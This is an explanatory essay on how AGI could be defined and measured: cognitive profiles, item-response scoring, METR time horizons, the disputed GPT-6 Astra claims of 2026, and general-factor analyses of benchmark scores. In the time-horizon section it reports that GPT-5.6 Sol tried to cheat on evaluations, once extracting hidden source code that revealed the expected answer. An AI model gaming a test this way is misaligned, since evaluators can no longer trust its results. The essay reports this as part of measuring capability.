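This is a strong argument for having cut-offs, but a weaker one for using a single cut-off for every purpose. Supporters of HiTOP suggest setting several cut-offs on the same scale, so that one level of distress might prompt a follow-up appointment and a higher one a course of therapy. Aftab similarly wants the DSM to disclose the evidence for each threshold and whether a different one would suit a different clinical goal.

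The same approach would work for AI. A hospital could require a high score for recognising its own mistakes, while a games company could ignore that score and look at the one for planning. Neither would need anyone to declare the system an AGI. But if a contract or law used the word "AGI", somebody would still need to decide what the term meant.

### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues have developed the most detailed plan for an AI profile. Like RDoC, it starts from functions that researchers have studied for decades, in this case the abilities psychologists and neuroscientists consider important to human thought. The table lists eight basic faculties, followed by two composite ones.

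| Faculty | What it covers | One ability in it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Working out where a sound comes from |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Controlling a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Noticing an unexpected change |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
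| Reasoning | Drawing sound conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular domains | Thinking up a new scientific hypothesis |
| Social cognition | Understanding and responding to other people | Negotiating with someone who wants something else |

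The composite faculties are there because a system might do well on separate tests of memory, planning and reasoning but still fail to use all three on one problem. The basic ones are there to help testers find the cause of such a failure. If a system keeps failing at long projects, its separate scores might show whether it plans badly or forgets the plan.

Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it. On memory, they therefore disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues, who give no credit for long-term storage when a model rereads its files. Burnell and colleagues measure only how much the system retains, for how long and how accurately. They admit that this is a problem when the system has tools. If it can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures searching instead of memory. They let each test's designers decide how to handle such cases,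 but insist that the people the system is compared with get the same tools.

A high score is not necessarily a reason to use a system, because the full list of abilities includes persuasion and deception, both under social skills, with a note that they could be harmful. The ten faculties don't cover a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, or its speed, which depends partly on hardware, so both need separate tests. A profile also cannot replace a trial of the system in its intended job.

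### From test results to a profile

To build a profile, testers would test the system on many tasks for each faculty, collect a human baseline on the same tasks, and then convert the results into percentiles. The tasks should range from very easy to very hard for people, because some tasks that people find easy are hard for AI. They should also vary in format, or a system that is good at multiple-choice questions might look good at reasoning.

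Even without an overall verdict, somebody has to turn many task results into one score per faculty. Averaging them is the simplest way. Burnell and colleagues also suggest item-response theory, a statistical method that takes into account how hard each question is. In its most basic version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability, *θ*, and the question's difficulty, *b*:

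P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two units higher. Testers estimate ability and difficulty from the pattern of answers, which lets them compare test-takers who answered different questions. The basic version of the model assumes that a question that is hard for one test-taker is hard for all. An AI system that solves the hard questions and fails the easy ones breaks that assumption, so its estimated ability could be misleading.

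Burnell and colleagues give two main reasons, besides the randomness in a model's answers, why every score needs a margin of error. One is the quality of the tasks, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable system look weak. The other is construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A test of attention that requires a lot of reading may actually measure reading, and repeating the test will not fix that.

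They describe three profiles that a system might have:

- It falls below the human median in at least one faculty, and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks.
- It beats the median in all ten, and will probably do well in many real-world settings.
- It reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, and so matches almost anyone in the sample at everything tested.

For the last of these, they considered a stricter standard of matching or beating the best person in the sample at every faculty. They point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate.

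Burnell and colleagues do not say that any of these profiles amounts to AGI. But anyone who wants a verdict could easily turn the second profile into a conjunctive rule that requires a system to reach the median in every faculty. They supply half of such a rule themselves when they write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence, but they do not claim the other half, that a system with no such weakness is an AGI.

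Most people would fail that rule. If abilities in the ten faculties were independent, only about one adult in 1,000 would beat the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, which makes this more common. If scores in each faculty followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in 11. A system could therefore fall short of the second profile while being more evenly capable than most of the adults in the sample.

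### The missing tests

All three profiles are of imaginary systems. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete profile of a real one, partly because tests are lacking. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties are public, but the plan calls for private ones.

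In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, to fill the gaps. Entrants had a month to design tests for those four faculties or for executive functions. The prizes totaled $200,000, with two $10,000 awards for each faculty and four $25,000 grand prizes.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes one of the winning entries for executive functions, a set of simple turn-based games. In some of them, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes halfway through. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake but kept building.

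The example shows how a narrow test can expose a particular weakness, here a failure to abandon a plan. But only five people tried the games, far from the large representative sample that a profile needs. zxsimon also sees no evidence yet that success in the games carries over to real work, and wonders whether a model's poor play reflects the best it can do. Psychologists have decades of research linking human test scores to performance at work, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each of the ten faculties relates to what an AI system can do in practice.

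The contest's other results are harder to assess. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* names GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, as one grand-prize winner. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that an AI wrote another grand-prize winner. The article is an opinion piece that recommends certain software products, and it offers no proof that an AI wrote the entry.

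A promising test of metacognition can still be far from finished. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) presents five measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, with a public leaderboard on Kaggle. Oliveira warns in the subtitle that they are "not a validated metacognition scale".

In November, DeepMind launched another benchmark and contest on Kaggle, this time about reliability. The benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It tests whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This is relevant to the randomness that makes a profile uncertain, but it does not fill the gaps in attention or social cognition.

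### Doing without the word

Burnell and colleagues decline to declare AGI, but they still treat it as the destination, as their title, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, shows. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) would drop that goal too. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, they argue that the term gets in the way of choosing good goals. In their view, people who use it seem to agree on an aim when they mean different things, and can put off hard decisions about what a system is for and whom it should benefit, because a general system will supposedly do everything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

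A profile only partly addresses this. Ten scores are more specific than one word, but they rank systems by how closely they resemble a capable adult, and choosing that standard means choosing a goal. Someone who wants a better tool for diagnosing cancer may have no use for good social cognition.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objects to the idea of an arrival date. He has said that AGI is not a moment in time, and in August 2025 he told CNBC that the term was not very useful. If abilities improve gradually and unevenly, he is right that no particular day need stand out. But his position is also convenient for a company whose charter is about AGI, because if there is no such moment, nobody can show that anyone missed it or announced it too early. A year later, however, OpenAI's president told reporters that he thought AGI had been reached.

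Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has defended vague terms by comparing AGI to the Bay Area. People disagree about where the region around San Francisco begins, but a driver leaving Chicago for it still knows to go west and roughly how much fuel to buy. Similarly, a government could start training inspectors for much more capable AI before anyone agreed on a definition of AGI. The border matters more towards the end of the trip, for example if the driver has promised to pay a passenger $100 on reaching the Bay Area and needs to know whether Sacramento counts.

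## One model under several rules: the GPT-6 Astra claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang both said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society examined their statements a week after Astra's launch and found no definition, test or standard of evidence in either. Huang wrote simply that "AGI has arrived". Brockman was more cautious. At the press briefing before the launch he conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to the New Stack report that Siegler quotes. He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

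OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether the company had reached AGI. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, lists three answers they gave within ten days. Sam Altman said in a Time article that the company was not quite there, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had come 80% of the way, and Brockman thought AGI had arrived.

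Anyone who wanted to check the claim therefore had to supply a rule, and the answer changes with the rule.

### Two scores on the same games

Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games on which Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The model plays one move at a time, sometimes for hundreds of moves, and reasons before each one in text that OpenAI keeps hidden. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, Astra carries forward only whatever notes it writes, not the hidden reasoning. Under the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software passes the hidden reasoning on to the next move and condenses the record when it gets too long.

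Astra therefore had to decide for itself what would be worth remembering when it scored 62.7%, whereas it scored 99.9% with the memory system that OpenAI built for it.

Astra's score depended more on whether its reasoning was kept than on how much it reasoned. Under the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% on a low effort setting and 62.7% on the highest. With the Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, even with reasoning switched off. In games Astra solved under both harnesses, it used about half as much text with the Adapter, probably because it did not have to work out the same rules again.

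OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra existed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which it published in July, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. A person playing these games doesn't lose her train of thought after every move, so it seems odd to impose that on a machine. The Standard harness, however, gives every model the same conditions, and outsiders cannot see what the Adapter preserves. Astra did not solve the games under the Standard conditions, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do.

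With a 90% pass mark, Astra is an AGI in one harness but not in the other. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the higher score, with a footnote about the changed settings.

ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

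### How long a task Astra can finish

METR measures something closer to a job. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

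The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Fitting the curve to these two horizons gives a β of about 0.8, and the same curve gives rough horizons for higher reliability levels.

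| Reliability required | GPT-5's time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Extension of the curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Extension of the curve |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The bottom rows are only an illustration. But few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got half of their tasks wrong, or even a fifth.

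Astra's horizon is much longer than GPT-5's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is its horizon at 50% reliability, the week has 40 hours, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for GPT-5, Astra's 80% horizon would be about seven hours. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because METR has found that the two horizons grow at very similar rates. On these numbers, if a rule declared AGI once a model could do a task that takes a person eight hours, Astra would qualify at 50% reliability but not at 80%.

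METR would object to such a rule whatever reliability it required. Its human testers start each task with little context, like a new hire, so an eight-hour task is less than a day's work for someone who knows the project. The tasks are also mostly technical, with results that a computer can check, and METR expects horizons on other kinds of work to differ enormously.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that its estimate depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

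Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

Astra's horizon also shrinks if it has to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this shorter horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes at 50% reliability. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, a rule about time horizons would have to state how much reasoning the model may write out as well as how often it must succeed.

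### Broader results

A criteria set would cover more than games and software. OpenAI published Astra's scores on several dozen tests, most alongside those of rival models.

| Test | What it covers | Astra | Best rival in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8%, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 70.2%, Claude Opus 5 |
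| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Many tests combined | 61.2 | 65.7, Claude Fable 5.1 |

Three Claude models would have passed a single threshold of 60% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Astra would have failed it. Astra's overall rank also depends on whose index is used. The research group Epoch AI ranked it first, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, although Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The Artificial Analysis index ranks Fable 5.1 above Astra. Given these rankings, anyone who thinks that AGI arrived with Astra has to explain why it did not arrive with Fable 5.1.

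Brockman would presumably point to computer use, which he singled out at the briefing. He said Astra could fill in forms and move through spreadsheets and web pages, often at superhuman speed. This is a better reason than another exam score, because much office work happens on a screen, and a system that can operate any program could attempt any of it. OpenAI estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 72.6% score includes partial credit for tasks that Astra didn't finish, and the unfinished parts would matter in an office.

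The definition in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is harder to apply. OpenAI tests this kind of professional work with GDPval, but it reported no score for Astra at launch, as EconoTimes (2026) pointed out, even though OpenAI's president associated the model with AGI.

The scores don't provide a cognitive profile either, because they are percentages of correct answers, whereas Burnell and colleagues would compare Astra with a sample of adults on the same tasks. The scores also don't settle the dispute about memory. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search what it read earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably still score its long-term storage at or near zero, while Burnell and colleagues would give it credit for whatever it retained.

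### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades. It found evidence on several of the abilities involved, but noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. It could list only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain from how they built it.

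The Society's survey also includes tests that would need a robot, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Most of the recent definitions leave out physical tasks, so failing such a test would count against Astra only for someone who still thinks general intelligence includes them.

The Society treats OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of what Astra can do, because the proof came from a more capable internal model. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test is not evidence of Astra's abilities. Otherwise, a company could claim general intelligence by combining the results of several models that are each good at a few things.

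Brockman and Huang made their claims about one model, not a company's whole set of models. A verdict on the whole set would be legitimate if it were labelled as such, and it might even suit a government that wants to know what a laboratory can do.

### How other researchers replied

Some who disagreed with Brockman and Huang thought Astra fell short. Shane Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026). In his view, Astra did not meet DeepMind's own definition, which requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that he thought it failed to meet OpenAI's definition as well (*DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, 2026). Legg works for a competitor, but his objection is fair, and a GDPval score would have helped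 OpenAI answer it.

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra could not. This is close to Chollet's criterion, and anyone with access to the model can look for an example by giving the same simple tasks to Astra and a child of that age.

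Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark leaves open whether Astra can do everything Goertzel can, which would be more than most definitions of AGI require. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how such models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better from far less reading.

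Blaise Agüera y Arcas disagreed for the opposite reason, because he thinks AGI arrived years earlier. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Developers train a language model on the narrow task of predicting the next word, but to do that well it has to learn a great deal about the world, and people can then ask it about anything. He suggests that language is therefore "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. This is not true of people, since some patients who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. If he is right, Astra is a better AGI than its predecessors but not the first.

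Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney rejected the claim because there is no stable definition to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold a verdict, but it does not show that Astra falls short. 虎嗅网 went further and treated the disagreement as proof that AGI had not arrived, arguing that a real arrival would end the debate. But the debate would continue, because Legg and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every one of Astra's scores and still disagree about AGI, since only one of them requires the full range of human abilities.

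### Later models

By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI gave these two and four others real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the two newest ranked highest on its index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

METR found a similar gap when it updated its time horizons that month (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The length of task that the best models could complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on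 Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Most adults could not design a useful AI evaluation or do a researcher's job at Epoch, so a system could fail at both and still match an ordinary person. These failures matter more under OpenAI's charter definition, because they concern paid work. They also contrast sharply with Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Models are strongest where a computer can check the answer, since developers can then train them on millions of attempts, and weaker where a person has to judge the quality of the work.

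In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80% reliability, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had found in its own research work. His benchmark figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Still, METR's own warnings give reason to expect a gap of this kind.

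Legg nevertheless became more optimistic. In September he kept to his long-standing forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. On 25 November he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If it does arrive by then, Brockman and Huang will have been less than sixteen months early by Legg's definition.

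## Whether AI abilities rise together

The index that ranked GPT-6 Astra just above Claude Fable 5.1 combines each model's results on many tests into one number. That number is a fair summary only to the extent that abilities rise together, and the case for a single threshold depends on the same condition.

### The general factor in people

In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The general factor, *g*, which is a single number for each person, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's results.

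Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites evidence that independently built sets of tests give general factors that correlate above 0.95, and that the general factor, *g*, predicts people's success at work and in education. He separates the correlation among test scores from its cause, which psychologists still dispute. Spearman proposed that every task draws on a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores would correlate without any such energy if each test used its own sample of many small mental processes, because the samples would overlap. A more recent theory holds that abilities help one another grow during development. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

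These explanations may not apply to machines, because a correlation describes a particular population. People have the same kind of brain and develop over many years, so whatever helps one ability often helps others. Krakauer points out that language models are an engineered series. Developers design each model to beat the last, train most models on overlapping text, and know which tests people will use to judge them. They can also spend heavily on one skill and neglect another.

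### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac tested whether language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. They studied 591 models, starting with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removing near-duplicates, partly by comparing names. Across 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, every correlation was positive and the average was 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, clearly more than in people.

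The tests explain part of the difference. A model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests give steadier scores that correlate more strongly. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, and scores on a narrow set of tests will correlate more strongly than scores on a broad one. Ilić and Gignac therefore call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only accumulated learning. Half of their models had no more than about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so these were mostly small systems, far from the leading ones.

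Later studies of other samples also found one large dimension. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) analysed base models, which have only learned to predict text, separately from chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores collected by Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer used published results for major releases.

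| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The last figure is less exceptional than it looks, because the share depends on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the main dimension captures

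share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

At a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 54% for twelve tests and 60% for five. Even five completely unrelated tests would give 20%.

Ren and colleagues tested whether AI safety tests measure anything besides general capability. They gave each chat model a capability score, its position on the main dimension, and compared it with the model's safety results. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, correlated with capability at 0.79. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, correlated at 0.62. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety tests would track capability. This is a problem for lists of AGI criteria, because ten differently named domains may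 supply much less than ten separate pieces of evidence.

Other researchers have found more than one dimension. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a 2023 analysis of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and his colleagues found three related factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) and an average correlation between tasks of 0.56. Burnell later co-wrote Google DeepMind's plan for cognitive profiles.

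In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed scores on six benchmarks for over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, although many of the models were variants of a few originals. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models reliably did better on the general factor. But after accounting for general ability, they found that skill at following instructions depended on how developers had tuned a model and hardly at all on its size. The tuning that improved this skill also tended to go with worse results on a test of looser, "soft" reasoning.

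They then ranked the models by the general factor alone. Only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% kept that position, although about 90% remained in the top 10%. A combined score can thus separate strong models from weak ones but still rank the very best models unreliably, and any dispute about AGI will be about those models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Astra's 166 points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which places models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because few models have scores on the same benchmarks. Old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and new ones are too hard for old models. But if models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, a statistician can compare A with C. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models this way, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks.

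The method applies the basic item-response formula to whole benchmarks, with *C* for a model's capability and *D* for a benchmark's difficulty. It adds a slope, *α*, which sets how quickly scores on a benchmark change as capability passes difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

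Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no human scores, so a score shows only how a model compares with other models. Anyone who wanted to declare AGI at 180 points would first have to give people the same tests to find out what a typical adult scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals between scores, so equal gains in points may not mean equal gains in ability.

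A single number summarizes AI test results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average, though Ho and colleagues call the idea that it captures everything plainly false. Epoch AI also found that benchmarks on different subjects rank models in much the same order. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

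Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the weighted sum of scores that captured the most variation captured only about half of it. The benchmarks covered a much wider range than Krakauer's five tests, including operating a computer, playing games and understanding video. A second weighted sum, barely distinguishable from noise, picked out models that were good at working through tasks on a computer but poor at video and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the writer recognised these as Anthropic's Claude models.

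Claude's weakness in mathematics has since shrunk. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of what their overall level would predict in mathematics, while Claude models kept their lead in software engineering. Because the mathematics gap narrowed so quickly, it looks more like a result of one company's priorities than a limit of the technology.

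### Why everything might rise at once

Progress over time can produce much of a large general factor, so the factor does not prove that one underlying ability drives the scores. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on a test of school word problems and 72% on a test of PhD-level science. Even if the two skills were otherwise unrelated, these trends would produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, which is higher than the usual correlation between human mental tests.

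When he removed the trend over time, however, the average correlation among his five tests fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the main dimension still captured 77% of the variation. Time therefore does not fully explain the correlation. But models released in the same month also differ in size and in how much their developers spent, and a developer with more money can buy more of everything that goes into a model. Ren and colleagues found that training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, correlated with MT-Bench results about as strongly as capability did.

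Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both fit the evidence, because benchmark scores would look roughly the same in each. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all.

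The choice of benchmarks strengthens the effect. Researchers mostly write tests for skills that developers want models to have, such as coding and mathematics, and developers then train for those skills. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used. These criteria are sensible for an index, but they tend to exclude skills with no commercial value. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the strong general factor it found as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Thomson's argument about people also applies to models, since tests that draw on overlapping training data would correlate even without a general ability.

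Krakauer thinks AI abilities are already becoming less closely correlated. He grouped models by period and analyzed their results on four tests. The main dimension captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among those from after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The groups contained eight, seven and four models, so the final drop could easily be due to chance.

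He also reports that when he removed the general factor from his five-test data, most of the remaining correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation, but removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally pushes the average to about −0.25 even if no specialisation exists. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and PhD-level science and between word problems and coding, are more informative because they suggest that there may be two groups of skills under the general factor.

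### Strong and weak in the same places

Even a perfect general factor would be compatible with jaggedness, because these correlations compare models only with one another, not with people. Suppose three models reach the 80th, 90th and 99th percentiles of human performance in mathematics, and the 1st, 2nd and 3rd percentiles in remembering what they learned last month. The two abilities would be almost perfectly correlated, but the best model would have a worse memory than about 97% of people.

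The abilities of real AI systems seem to rise together to some extent. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities in several AI systems and found that the systems had similar strengths and weaknesses but different overall levels. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities. Action planning and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, were among the weakest.

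Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring jaggedness directly because it affects how safely and easily people can use a model. In a stark example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage and full marks in mathematics. GPT-4 also scored zero for storage. Factor analysis depends on differences in scores, so it cannot detect an ability that every model lacks, just as it cannot detect one that every person has equally. A researcher could therefore find a near-perfect general factor in a set of models that all had the same serious gap.

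More recent models still had trouble learning from experience in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which introduced a test based on a complex board game. Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that this weakness may be shrinking.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes jaggedness to a few missing abilities, among them metacognition and the updating of knowledge. A student who gets a D can notice that something is wrong and work harder, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, apparently lacked the self-monitoring to make good use of the feedback and tools it had in a chess endgame. The paper assumes this explanation without testing it, and acknowledges that a later model may handle the endgame. If the explanation is right, adding one missing ability would fix many weaknesses, and skills that now look separate would start to improve together.

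### When a human test measures something else

If a ten-year-old cannot count the r's in "raspberry", she probably has trouble with spelling or counting. Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, often whole words or parts of words, and replaces each with a code, so the model does not receive the letters. Burnell and colleagues see models' difficulties with spelling as a sign of how much information this process loses. The question therefore partly tests whether a model has learned how its tokens are spelled. A wrong answer is fair evidence about the child's reading, but poor evidence about the reading of a model that writes good essays.

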